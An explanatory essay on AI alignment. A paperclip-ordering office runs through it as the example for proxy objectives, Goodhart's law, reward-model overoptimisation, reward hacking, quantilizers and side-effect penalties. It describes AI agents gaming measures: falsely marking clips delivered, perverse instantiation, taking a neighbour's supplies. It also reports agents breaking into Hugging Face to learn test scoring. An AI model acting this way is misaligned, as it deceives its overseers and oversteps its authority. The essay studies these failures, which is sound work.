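A system aligned with instructions does what the user tells it to. Taken literally, the office's request permits D. A system aligned with expressed intentions does what the user means, which here is to get about 1,000 clips honestly by Friday at an ordinary price, and B does that. A system aligned with revealed preferences follows the preferences that people's behaviour shows, so it will choose A if someone from the office has walked to the shop every time the clips ran out.

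Informed preferences, which Gabriel's abstract calls ideal preferences, are what the user would want if rational and well informed. The manager may not have counted the hour of staff time in A, and might switch to B if she did. A system aligned with interests does what is good for the user, even if the user wants something else. It might tell the office to email the board papers and stop buying paperclips. A system aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society sees it, so it also considers people who had no part in the request, such as the neighbours who own the box.

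For an honest and careful manager, intentions, informed preferences and values all favour B. They diverge if the manager actually wants the neighbours' box. Her instructions and intentions would then favour D, and her preferences might too, even her informed ones. If nobody would ever find out, D might not clearly be against her interests either. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences can be adaptive, meaning that people adjust what they want to what they can get. For example, staff who have only ever had flimsy paperclips may have stopped wishing for better ones.

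Gabriel recommended principles that combine these elements. He thought the main difficulty was finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. The paper defines values as criteria that people use in making choices and don't treat merely as means to something else. Researchers can then ask users which criteria guided their past choices. That makes values easier to collect, but it doesn't settle what to do when the manager's criteria conflict with her neighbours'.

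### When raters use different standards

Developers have to deal with many people's standards at once. They often train a reward model, a program that scores answers, on raters' choices between pairs of answers. Raters may choose differently because they care about different things, but the reward model has to give each answer a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains how these scores rank the answers.

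The usual method assumes that each answer has a true score, u, and that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

p(a, b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

If two options have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable. Training fits the scores to the recorded preferences as closely as possible. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied what happens when the preferences also depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's judgement but doesn't appear in the data, such as the rater's income or the standard they had in mind.

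They proved that the reward model then ranks answers by a Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives. With N alternatives, BC(a) = (1/N) × the sum of p(a, b) over every alternative b, where p(a, b) is the probability that a rater prefers a to b, and p(a, a) = 1/2.

The proof is fairly simple if we ignore a small penalty on extreme scores. With the best-fitting scores, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the recorded one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as the recorded averages. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any answer any score.

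Suppose raters compare answers recommending A, B and C. Sixty percent care about speed and rank them A, B, C. The other forty percent want to use as little staff time as possible and break ties by choosing the lower price, so they rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often raters prefer each option to the others.

| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
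| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Most raters put A first, and A beats each of the other options by 60 to 40. But B gets the highest Borda score, because every rater prefers it to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, describes this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head.

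C affects the result even though it would miss the Friday deadline. If the developers leave C out, A's count is 0.55 and B's is 0.45, so A comes first. The ranking of two good options can therefore depend on which bad option the raters also saw.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If half of the speed group pretended to rank the options A, C, B, then B would beat C only 70 percent of the time. B's count would fall to 0.53, and A would win.

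Another problem is that a comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't discuss the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which helps most users a little and harms poorer students a lot. Developers could prevent this by averaging how useful each answer was to each user, but they would need to measure usefulness on a common scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead proposed a reward model that estimates a distribution of possible scores for each answer, so that a wide spread can reveal disagreement.

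Real training doesn't match the theorem exactly. The survey reports Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast space of possible answers and changes as developers collect more data. The Borda result is still a good reason not to assume that most raters would choose an answer with a high reward.

### What shopping agents choose

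A shopping agent that has to buy something will use some standard, even if the user hasn't given it one. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a mock online shop. The agents were told to find someone a "good" product, that the person hadn't specified any requirements, and to judge what would suit a typical person. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The categories included toothpaste, office lamps and staplers.

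Different models chose different products from the same page. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit fitness watch 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25 percent of the time. Some stapler brands never sold.

To find out why, Allouah and colleagues randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They fitted a formula much like the one for reward models, but with eight options instead of two. All three models favoured lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews, but to different degrees. For a product with a 10 percent chance of selection, a rating 0.1 higher raised that chance to 15.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20.3 percent with GPT-4.1. An "Overall Pick" label raised it to 19.9 percent with GPT-4.1 and 42.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

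An office might reasonably weigh price against ratings in any of these ways. The effect of position is harder to defend. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two. An assumption that shops put their better products at the top wouldn't explain why their column preferences differed. Telling the agents to ignore position had little effect.

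The researchers also ran tests in which one listing dominated the rest, as A dominates E. The listings were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating. When the discount was 1 percent, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper listing more than 63 percent of the time and GPT-4o more than 25 percent. GPT-4.1, a newer model, missed a slightly lower price about 9 percent of the time. When the better listing was rated 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 28.7 percent of trials. Larger differences led to fewer errors. Unusual product preferences can't explain these failures, because the products were otherwise the same.

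The agents did better when the user's wishes were explicit. The newest models in the study made almost no errors when the prompt specified a budget, a colour or a brand. A prompt to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, though a product's position still had some effect. So an office that asks for the cheapest paperclips by Friday should get a more predictable answer than one that asks for good ones.

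Leaving the standard for "best" open also lets other people influence the choice. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite one seller's product description to appeal to the shopping agents, without inventing any features. Sales changed significantly in a quarter of the combinations of product and model, and one mousepad gained 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1. Updates to the agents also affected the choice. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

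These experiments had no human shoppers for comparison, so they don't show that the agents chose worse than people would have. The pages were also simpler than those of a real shop, and developers have since released newer models, which may choose differently.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a later study, examines how far an agent should go once it has found something suitable. It gives shopping agents a series of possible actions, from recommending a product to adding it to the cart to buying it. In one version, the agent is told that the user has delegated the purchase and doesn't want interruptions. In another, the agent only advises. The study also describes a safeguard in which a second, cheaper model is given the shopper's stated concern and the product information but not the standing instruction about buying. If this model finds the information insufficient to justify a purchase,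 the software lets the agent do no more than ask for confirmation. An office agent with such a safeguard could correctly conclude that B was best and still have to ask before spending the $7.

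## How an incomplete standard leads to extreme choices

A sensible-looking standard can lead to a bad order, even if a confirmation step gives the office a chance to catch it. An underspecified request leaves several standards open, whereas a proxy objective is a single fixed standard that stands in for what the office wants but doesn't quite match it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this mismatch matters when the proxy ranks outcomes differently than the true objective would. A proxy can therefore give every outcome the wrong score and still lead to a good choice, as long as it ranks them correctly.

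Underspecified requests and poor proxies can occur separately. If a system replies "A is soonest, B is cheapest" and waits for an answer, the request is underspecified but the system has not used a proxy. The request "Buy 1,000 clips from whichever shop lists the lowest price" is almost fully specified, but the listed price is a poor proxy for the total cost if one shop adds $15 for postage.

A system that settles an open request by adopting one measurable standard turns underspecification into proxy error. Suppose it adopts cost per clip. If it compares only the walk to the shop with the online order, it picks the online order, as the office would. Once it also considers the factory, it picks 100,000 clips for $302, and if the factory will sell any quantity, it keeps moving to larger orders. The standard and the office's wishes stay the same, and only the search widens. Ignoring the total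 bill does no harm when both options are small orders, but it leads the system to choose far too many clips once large orders are available.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers with people who write contracts, since both have to express their goals in incomplete terms. A supplier who exploits a gap in a contract may lose a customer or end up in court, but neither risk restrains a program that minimises cost per clip.

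### Paperclips and everything else

People in the office care about many things besides paperclips, and most of them use the same money, time and space. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically. A state of the world consists of L attributes, such as the stock of clips, the cash in the bank and the staff's free hours. A person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only J of the L attributes, and the machine raises the proxy as far as the resources allow.

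For example, suppose the office has 10 units of resources to divide between clips, x, and everything else, y. The true value of a split to the office is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of x or y adds less than the one before. The system's proxy is ln x, which omits everything else.

| Clips (x) | Everything else (y) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
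| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | -0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | -2.30 |

The office starts with too few clips, so moving from 2 units to 5 raises both the proxy and the true value. After that the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls, and at 8 units the office is no better off than when it started. The true value falls fastest at the end, where going from 9.9 units to 9.99 adds less than 0.01 to the proxy and lowers the true value by 2.29.

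Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first proved that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. If one weren't, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

The minimum might be tolerable, but their main theorem gives conditions under which it is arbitrarily bad. For every level of true value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Then optimizing any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it mentions, and omits at least one, will eventually lead to a state worth no more than u, however low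 u is.

The proof extends the same idea to any u, however low. Because the set is compact, some state has the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. From that state, the machine can raise the proxy further by taking from an omitted attribute. The new state scores higher than any state worth u or more, so it must be worth less than u. In the table, (8, 2) has the highest proxy score among states worth at least 2.77, and every state beyond it is worth less.

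Both conditions matter. If a lease obliges the office to keep at least 3 units for everything else, the system stops at (7, 3), which is worth 3.04 and still better than the starting point. If the lease protects only 1 unit, the system stops at (9, 1), which is worse than the start but far from ruinous. Compactness fails if the true value is x + y, as it might be for a wholesaler that can always swap clips for staples at the same price. Moving resources between the two then does no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns and some technical conditions guarantee compactness. Most things an office wants have diminishing returns.

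One example of the model is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but their proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes this proxy, overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same thing happens whichever two of the four attributes the proxy includes.

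The theorem describes where optimisation ends if it continues indefinitely, but not how quickly it gets there. An agent that compares five shops and stops may stay in the good part of the table. The machine in the model also has no information about the person's wishes except the proxy, which is truer of a cost-minimising program than of a language model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the machine could still do good if it left the omitted attributes unchanged or, under further assumptions, if the person kept revising the proxy.

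### Four ways a measure stops working

Omitting attributes is only one way a proxy can fail. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind such failures: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

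Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the measure. Suppose the system scores 100 paperclip suppliers, and each score is the supplier's true value plus an independent error. Both have a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest score favours suppliers that are good, but it also favours suppliers with lucky errors. Because the true value and the error vary equally, each contributes half of a high score on average:

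expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)) = score / 2.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winning score averages about 3.55. The supplier with that score is worth about 1.77 on average.

| Suppliers compared | Average winning score | Average true value of the winner |
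|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this kind of disappointment the optimizer's curse in 2006. The measure can be right on average across all the suppliers and still overrate the one the office picks. *Goodhart's Curse*, a LessWrong article about Yudkowsky's term, combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law: optimising a proxy tends to select cases where the proxy is too high.

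An office that compares 10,000 suppliers this way will be more disappointed than one that compares ten, but it will get a better supplier. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, because a system can use Bayesian reasoning to discount its scores. The discount corrects the system's expectations, but it can change the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 implies an expected true value of 1.5, whereas a score of 3.5 with an error variance of 3, perhaps from a shop with four reviews, implies only about 0.88.

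*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's original post, questions whether this belongs under Goodhart's law. The reply favors keeping the name for cases where something unexpected goes wrong, and some error is expected from an imperfect measure. That seems reasonable for the office, since the error would do some harm but ignoring the scores would do more.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which anyone checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In one, the measure was always a simplification, but the error was too small to notice. Suppose n boxes of clips are worth 10n - 0.1n² to the office, where the second term is the nuisance of storing them. The office has only ordered one to five boxes at a time, so the system learns that n boxes are worth about 10n. For five boxes, it predicts 50 and the true value is 47.5.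 For 100 boxes, it predicts 1,000 and the true value is 0, and every further box lowers the true value. In the other form, the relationship changes at some point, for instance when an order is so heavy that it comes on a lorry that can't enter the street. *Embedded Agency* notes that such sharp changes make extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than the regressional kind.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what it used to indicate. Suppliers that confirm orders within the hour might tend to deliver on time, because a well-staffed warehouse does both, so an agent that chooses one of them will probably get its clips on time. But pestering a slow supplier into confirming within the hour won't make the clips arrive sooner. More directly, the agent could mark the clips as delivered in the office's stock spreadsheet. Manheim and Garrabrant call that metric manipulation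 and give the example of a teacher who changes the students' grades.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different goals. If sellers know that agents favour a high rating, some will buy fake reviews, and the rating will become less informative because agents use it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from the "cobra effect", in which the person in charge creates the bad incentive. The name comes from a story, which they treat as doubtful, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Similarly, if an office paid staff a cent for every loose paperclip they handed in, staff might take paperclips out of the boxes in the cupboard to hand in.

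These mechanisms often work together. Fake reviews make the errors in the scores larger, and the agent that compares the most sellers is also the most likely to find the best fake. Distinguishing the mechanisms still helps, because the office can allow for noise by discounting a score, but that won't correct a false entry in the spreadsheet.

### Smiles, locked cupboards and edges

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine meets the stated criteria of its goal but defeats the intention behind it. His best-known example, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the goal "make us smile". Paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin would achieve this faster and more reliably than telling jokes. According to an essay published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom then considered what would happen if programmers barred the machine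 from interfering directly with the muscles. He thought this would fail too, because the machine could stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

Searle's customer couldn't rule out every bad hamburger either, but a waiter doesn't look for new ways to spoil one. A strong optimiser searches for the method that scores highest on its measure, so when a clause rules out one method, it moves to the next best. But *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, points out that such failures presuppose that someone has already succeeded in building an unprecedentedly competent agent.

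Less competent systems could also satisfy the words of a request while defeating their purpose, without doing anything extreme. For example, an agent asked to make sure that an office's paperclip cupboard never runs out could lock it. The paperclips would last, but no one could use them.

*Edge Instantiation*, an article on Yudkowsky's term of the same name, describes the idea as a special case of Bostrom's. The highest-scoring solution may lie at an extreme of the possible solutions, where people would call it a very unnatural example of what they wanted, or no example at all. Ordering a million clips from the factory is an edge instantiation of a cheap way to get clips, but locking the cupboard isn't. The omitted-attribute theorem gives one reason to expect extreme solutions, since the machine in it keeps going until the omitted attributes reach their lowest possible values. *Edge Instantiation*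 adds that asking for a solution that is merely good enough might not remove the problem.

A solution can surprise the manager without being perverse. If the agent discovered that the office printer has a built-in stapler and the board papers don't need clips, she would probably be pleased, although she hadn't thought of it. The test is whether she would accept the solution once she understood it, and a score for cost or speed doesn't measure this.

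### Measuring overoptimisation

Language models let researchers measure how a proxy fails as optimisation increases. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human raters. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable internal numbers of a model. The researchers used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, the proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

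They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, much as the office's system picks from n suppliers. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained with the proxy's score as the reward. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to measure how far each method moved the model's answers from their starting point. For best-of-n, it is log n - (n - 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which gives about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

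The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were close to

best-of-n: R = d(α - βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α - β log d).

α reflects how useful the proxy is at the start, and β reflects how quickly it fails. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it with up to 60,000, so its fit beyond 1,000 was a prediction.

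Larger proxies and more training data slowed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but peaked at about the same distance.

Random error alone would have kept the gold score rising, as in the table of suppliers, so Gao and colleagues concluded that something else was involved. They thought it was mostly extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit. They didn't expect adversarial Goodhart because their models weren't capable enough, but they warned that the curves might no longer hold once models were. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how a test was scored, which suggests that the warning was reasonable.

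Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but later experiments found similar curves. Some newer training methods learn directly from people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also described these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length, a suspected cause, didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

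*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It used information theory to derive an upper limit on performance, based on how much preference data the proxy had learned from, and proved that a procedure could reach that limit. The law accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the experiments. It held for different model sizes and levels of noise, and for both best-of-n and a method that shifts a model's probabilities towards higher-scoring answers. So the pattern doesn't seem to be limited to older models. All this work still measures quality with another model, though, and any gap between that model and what people want would add to the gap in the curves.

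*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines how a small error in a proxy objective can do serious harm. In its example, the true objective rewards only a final goal, while the proxy also gives a small reward for a step on the way. Suppose the office's agent earns 100 points for each finished set of board papers, which it can finish once every hundred days, for an average of one point a day. Suppose the proxy also gives 5 points for each day the cupboard stays full, and clipping the papers would empty it for most of the hundred days. Although 5 points is only a twentieth of the reward for the papers, the agent can collect it every day, so it earns more by never using the clips.

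### When a proxy stays safe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the developers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. Yet it also proves a result it calls Goldilocks' law: under certain conditions, for any amount of detail, some proxy improves on the present if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited. This doesn't identify a suitable proxy for the office, but it suggests that proxies fail because of how hard the agent pursues them, as well as what they omit.

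Some of the disagreement is about what counts as failure. Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional Goodhart is unavoidable with any inexact measure. This is true if failure means a gap between the score and the result, but the result doesn't necessarily get worse. With 10,000 suppliers, the winner fell short of its score by 2.72 but was still the best buy in the table.

Whether the result gets worse depends partly on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same simple model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. Goodhart's law is weak when the error is normally distributed. But if extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal (the error has a heavier tail), the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores.

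For example, suppose one supplier in a thousand has a misplaced decimal point in its price, which adds 20 to its score and nothing to its true value. Among 100 suppliers, such an error is unlikely, and the winner's true value averages about 1.6. Among 1,000, an error is likely, and a supplier with one always wins because of the extra 20 points. This lowers the winner's average true value to about 1.0, so the office would have done better to look at fewer suppliers.

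Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso extended this to language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a model near its starting point. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can still obtain an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before, because occasionally giving an answer with an enormous score hardly changes the divergence. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty steadily improves the results. The reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warned that future sources of reward might not.

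A comment in the LessWrong discussion *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* uses related theorems to argue that selecting very hard for a proxy isn't always harmful. The discussion also includes an objection to modelling the proxy as true value plus error. This model suggests that the proxy always contains the true value, but a really bad measure might not reflect it at all. The example with ten units of resources supports a similar worry. There, the proxy ln x exceeds the true value by -ln y, so the error is largest when the system spends the most on clips. Because the error depends on the system's choices, theorems that assume independence don't apply.

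One could instead require a proxy whose expected score can never rise while the expected true value falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls such a proxy unhackable. This condition is extremely hard to meet. Suppose three suppliers have true values of 0, 1 and 10, and the proxy scores them 0, 9 and 10. The order is right, so a system that picks one supplier can never lower the true value by raising the score. But suppose the system can also choose at random. Tossing a coin between the worst supplier and the best gives an expected true value of 5 and an expected score of 5. Switching to the middle supplier raises the score to 9 and lowers the true value to 1.

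Skalse and colleagues proved that when every random policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when it is equivalent to the true reward or gives everything the same score. Useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies. The theorem rules out a guarantee covering every possible change, but it does not show that every change an optimiser makes will be harmful. For example, the first three units the office moved into clips were an improvement, even though the proxy was hackable.

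*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) uses this gap to show that an optimiser can avoid the decline by stopping early, if it has a limit on how far the proxy might be from the true reward. It stops as soon as the next step could do harm under any true reward within that limit. Suppose the office's true value is ln x + w ln y and the system has been told only that w lies between 0.5 and 1. A cautious system stops at x = 5, because going further would lower the value if w were 1. If w is really 0.5, the best choice was x = 6.67, and the office gets a value of 2.41 instead of 2.50. The loss is small here, but someone had to supply the limits on w, and a system that hadn't been told about "everything else" would have had no reason to stop.

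Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, started from something easier to observe, namely how well the proxy tracks the true reward under a system's existing behaviour. Let r be that correlation, and let g be the improvement in the proxy, in standard deviations. For a single choice like the office's, their result says that the true improvement, also in standard deviations, is at least

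(g - √((1 - r²)D)) / r,

where D is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how much the choices have changed. To calculate it, take each option's new frequency minus its old one, square the difference, divide by the old frequency, and add up the results.

Suppose the office has bought equally often from four suppliers, and its cost measure has a correlation of 0.8 with how satisfied it was. If it splits its orders between the two best-scoring suppliers, D is 1. If these score 0.9 standard deviations above the average, the office gains at least 0.375. If it buys only from the best supplier, which scores 1.3, D is 3 and the guaranteed gain falls to about 0.33, even though the proxy score is higher. In either case, the actual gain may be larger than the guaranteed one.

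The guarantee disappears for an option the office has never chosen, because the calculation then divides by zero. The office might have records of hundreds of orders in which cheaper clips meant a happier manager, but no record of taking clips from the neighbours' cupboard.

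## Asking for something good enough instead of the best

When a system searches widely for the best option, small omissions in its standard for "best" lead to bad choices. Several proposed remedies therefore drop or weaken the requirement to find the best. Depending on the remedy, the system stops at the first acceptable option, chooses at random among good ordinary ones, or loses points for disturbing its surroundings.

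### Satisficing

Economists traditionally assumed that decision-makers could calculate which option was best. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), doubted that real people or firms work this way. He proposed satisficing instead, in which a person sets an aspiration level, examines options in turn and takes the first one that reaches that level. The encyclopedia entry *Satisficing Behavior* notes that Simon also applied the idea to games, where a player needs only a good move.

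Suppose the office will accept 1,000 clips by Friday for at most $35 in total. If the system considers the $32 trip to the shop first, it stops there and never checks the online order, which costs $9. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than 60 years of research and concludes that satisficing is typically inferior to optimisation under risk, where people know the odds, but can be highly effective under uncertainty, where they don't.

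But taking the neighbours' box, at $2, also clears the threshold. If the system considers that option first, it takes the box and stops. A threshold sets how much of the measured quantity is enough, but adds nothing to what the system measures. A stricter threshold can make matters worse. With a limit of $5, theft is the only one of the five options that passes.

A satisficer may also overshoot if "good enough" refers to certainty. The online order has a 95 percent chance of arriving by Friday. If the manager wants to be 99.9 percent sure, two independent orders give only 99.75 percent, so the system places three and the office ends up with 3,000 clips. A system that maximises its chance of having at least 1,000 has no stopping point, since each further order raises the chance slightly. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical system with a capped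 goal that obsessively counts the paperclips it already has.

The post's satisficer has a target of nine paperclips on average, which it meets once it is 90 percent sure of having built ten. Thresholds on averages have a different weakness. If the office asks for at least 1,000 clips on average, the online order falls short, because a 95 percent chance of 1,000 averages 950. A factory order for 100,000 with a 2 percent chance of arriving by Friday averages 2,000, so it meets the threshold. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* studies agents that try to make an average equal a target instead of exceeding it. That removes the reward for excess, but a 1 percent chance of 100,000 clips still meets the target because it averages exactly 1,000.

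### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) replace the threshold with a random choice among the better ordinary actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the AI safety institute where she worked, describes the procedure, which for the office would go like this:

1. Start with a base distribution, which gives every possible action a probability. It could reflect how often people in offices get paperclips in each way.
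2. Score the actions by the system's standard, such as total cost, and sort them from best to worst.
3. Pick a fraction q, say 10 percent. Go down the list, keeping actions until their base probabilities add up to q.
4. Choose at random among the kept actions, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If q is 100 percent, the system simply imitates ordinary behaviour. As q shrinks, it comes closer to maximising over everything people ever do.

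The bound on harm follows from the fourth step. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and let h(a) be the harm it does, which is never negative. The kept actions have a total probability of q, so the system divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1. It gives the other actions a probability of zero. Its probability of taking any action, p(a), is therefore at most γ(a)/q, and

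expected harm = Σ p(a)h(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways to get paperclips, and the cheapest is theft. If q is 10 percent, the system keeps the best 100 and picks one at random, so its chance of stealing is 1 in 100. A maximiser would always steal, and someone following the base distribution would steal 1 time in 1,000. If q is 1 percent, the system keeps only ten ways, and the chance of theft rises to 1 in 10.

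Nobody has to know which action is the harmful one. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. This is because, if any action might be the harmful one, a system can guarantee the bound only by never making an action more than 1/q times as likely as before. A quantilizer gives that full increase to the actions with the highest scores.

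Quantilizers also partly answer the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its job, since maximising is a very effective way to clear a threshold. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing the job to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. That condition may become harder to meet if offices routinely hand purchasing to software that looks for the lowest price.

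### When the bound offers little protection

The bound depends on how often harmful actions occur in the base distribution. If office staff steal from the neighbours' cupboard on one in twenty trips for paperclips, a quantilizer with q at 10 percent could steal half the time. *When to use quantilization* defends the assumption that ordinary actions are mostly safe by arguing that people may forget some possible failures when they write a standard, but ought not to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This seems right for mistakes that people recognise, but staff who have always borrowed from next door may not think of it as a mistake.

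A base distribution could also have nothing to do with human habits. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers in its analysis, but gives them a base distribution in which all outcomes are equally likely. This distribution gives an order from a shop no more weight than a burglary, so the quantilizer loses most of the protection Taylor had in mind.

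Repeated use also weakens the protection. If each order carries a 1 percent chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft in 100 independent orders is about 63 percent. Plans with several steps can weaken it further. Suppose a burglary takes three unusual steps, and people take each one 1 time in 100, so the whole sequence has a base probability of one in a million. A system that quantilizes each step separately, with q at 10 percent, can make each step ten times as likely and the burglary 1,000 times as likely. If it quantilizes once over complete plans, the burglary becomes at most ten times as likely, but the system then needs a base distribution over complete plans, which is harder to obtain.

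Even a small probability of harm also matters when the harm is enormous. If one in a million ordinary ways of getting paperclips causes a $20 million warehouse fire, the expected harm under the base distribution is $20. Under the quantilizer it could be $200, which is more than the few dollars saved on paperclips. MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers depend on the base distribution and reported Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have extreme consequences. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

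### Penalties for side effects

Another approach lets the system search for a high score but subtracts points for changing other things. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) proposes a measure of such changes called relative reachability. A state of the world is fully reachable if the system is already in it, less reachable the more steps it would take to get there, and unreachable if no series of steps leads to it. The system loses points for actions that make states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. Melting down the office chairs for wire would lose the system many points, because it couldn't turn the wire back into chairs.

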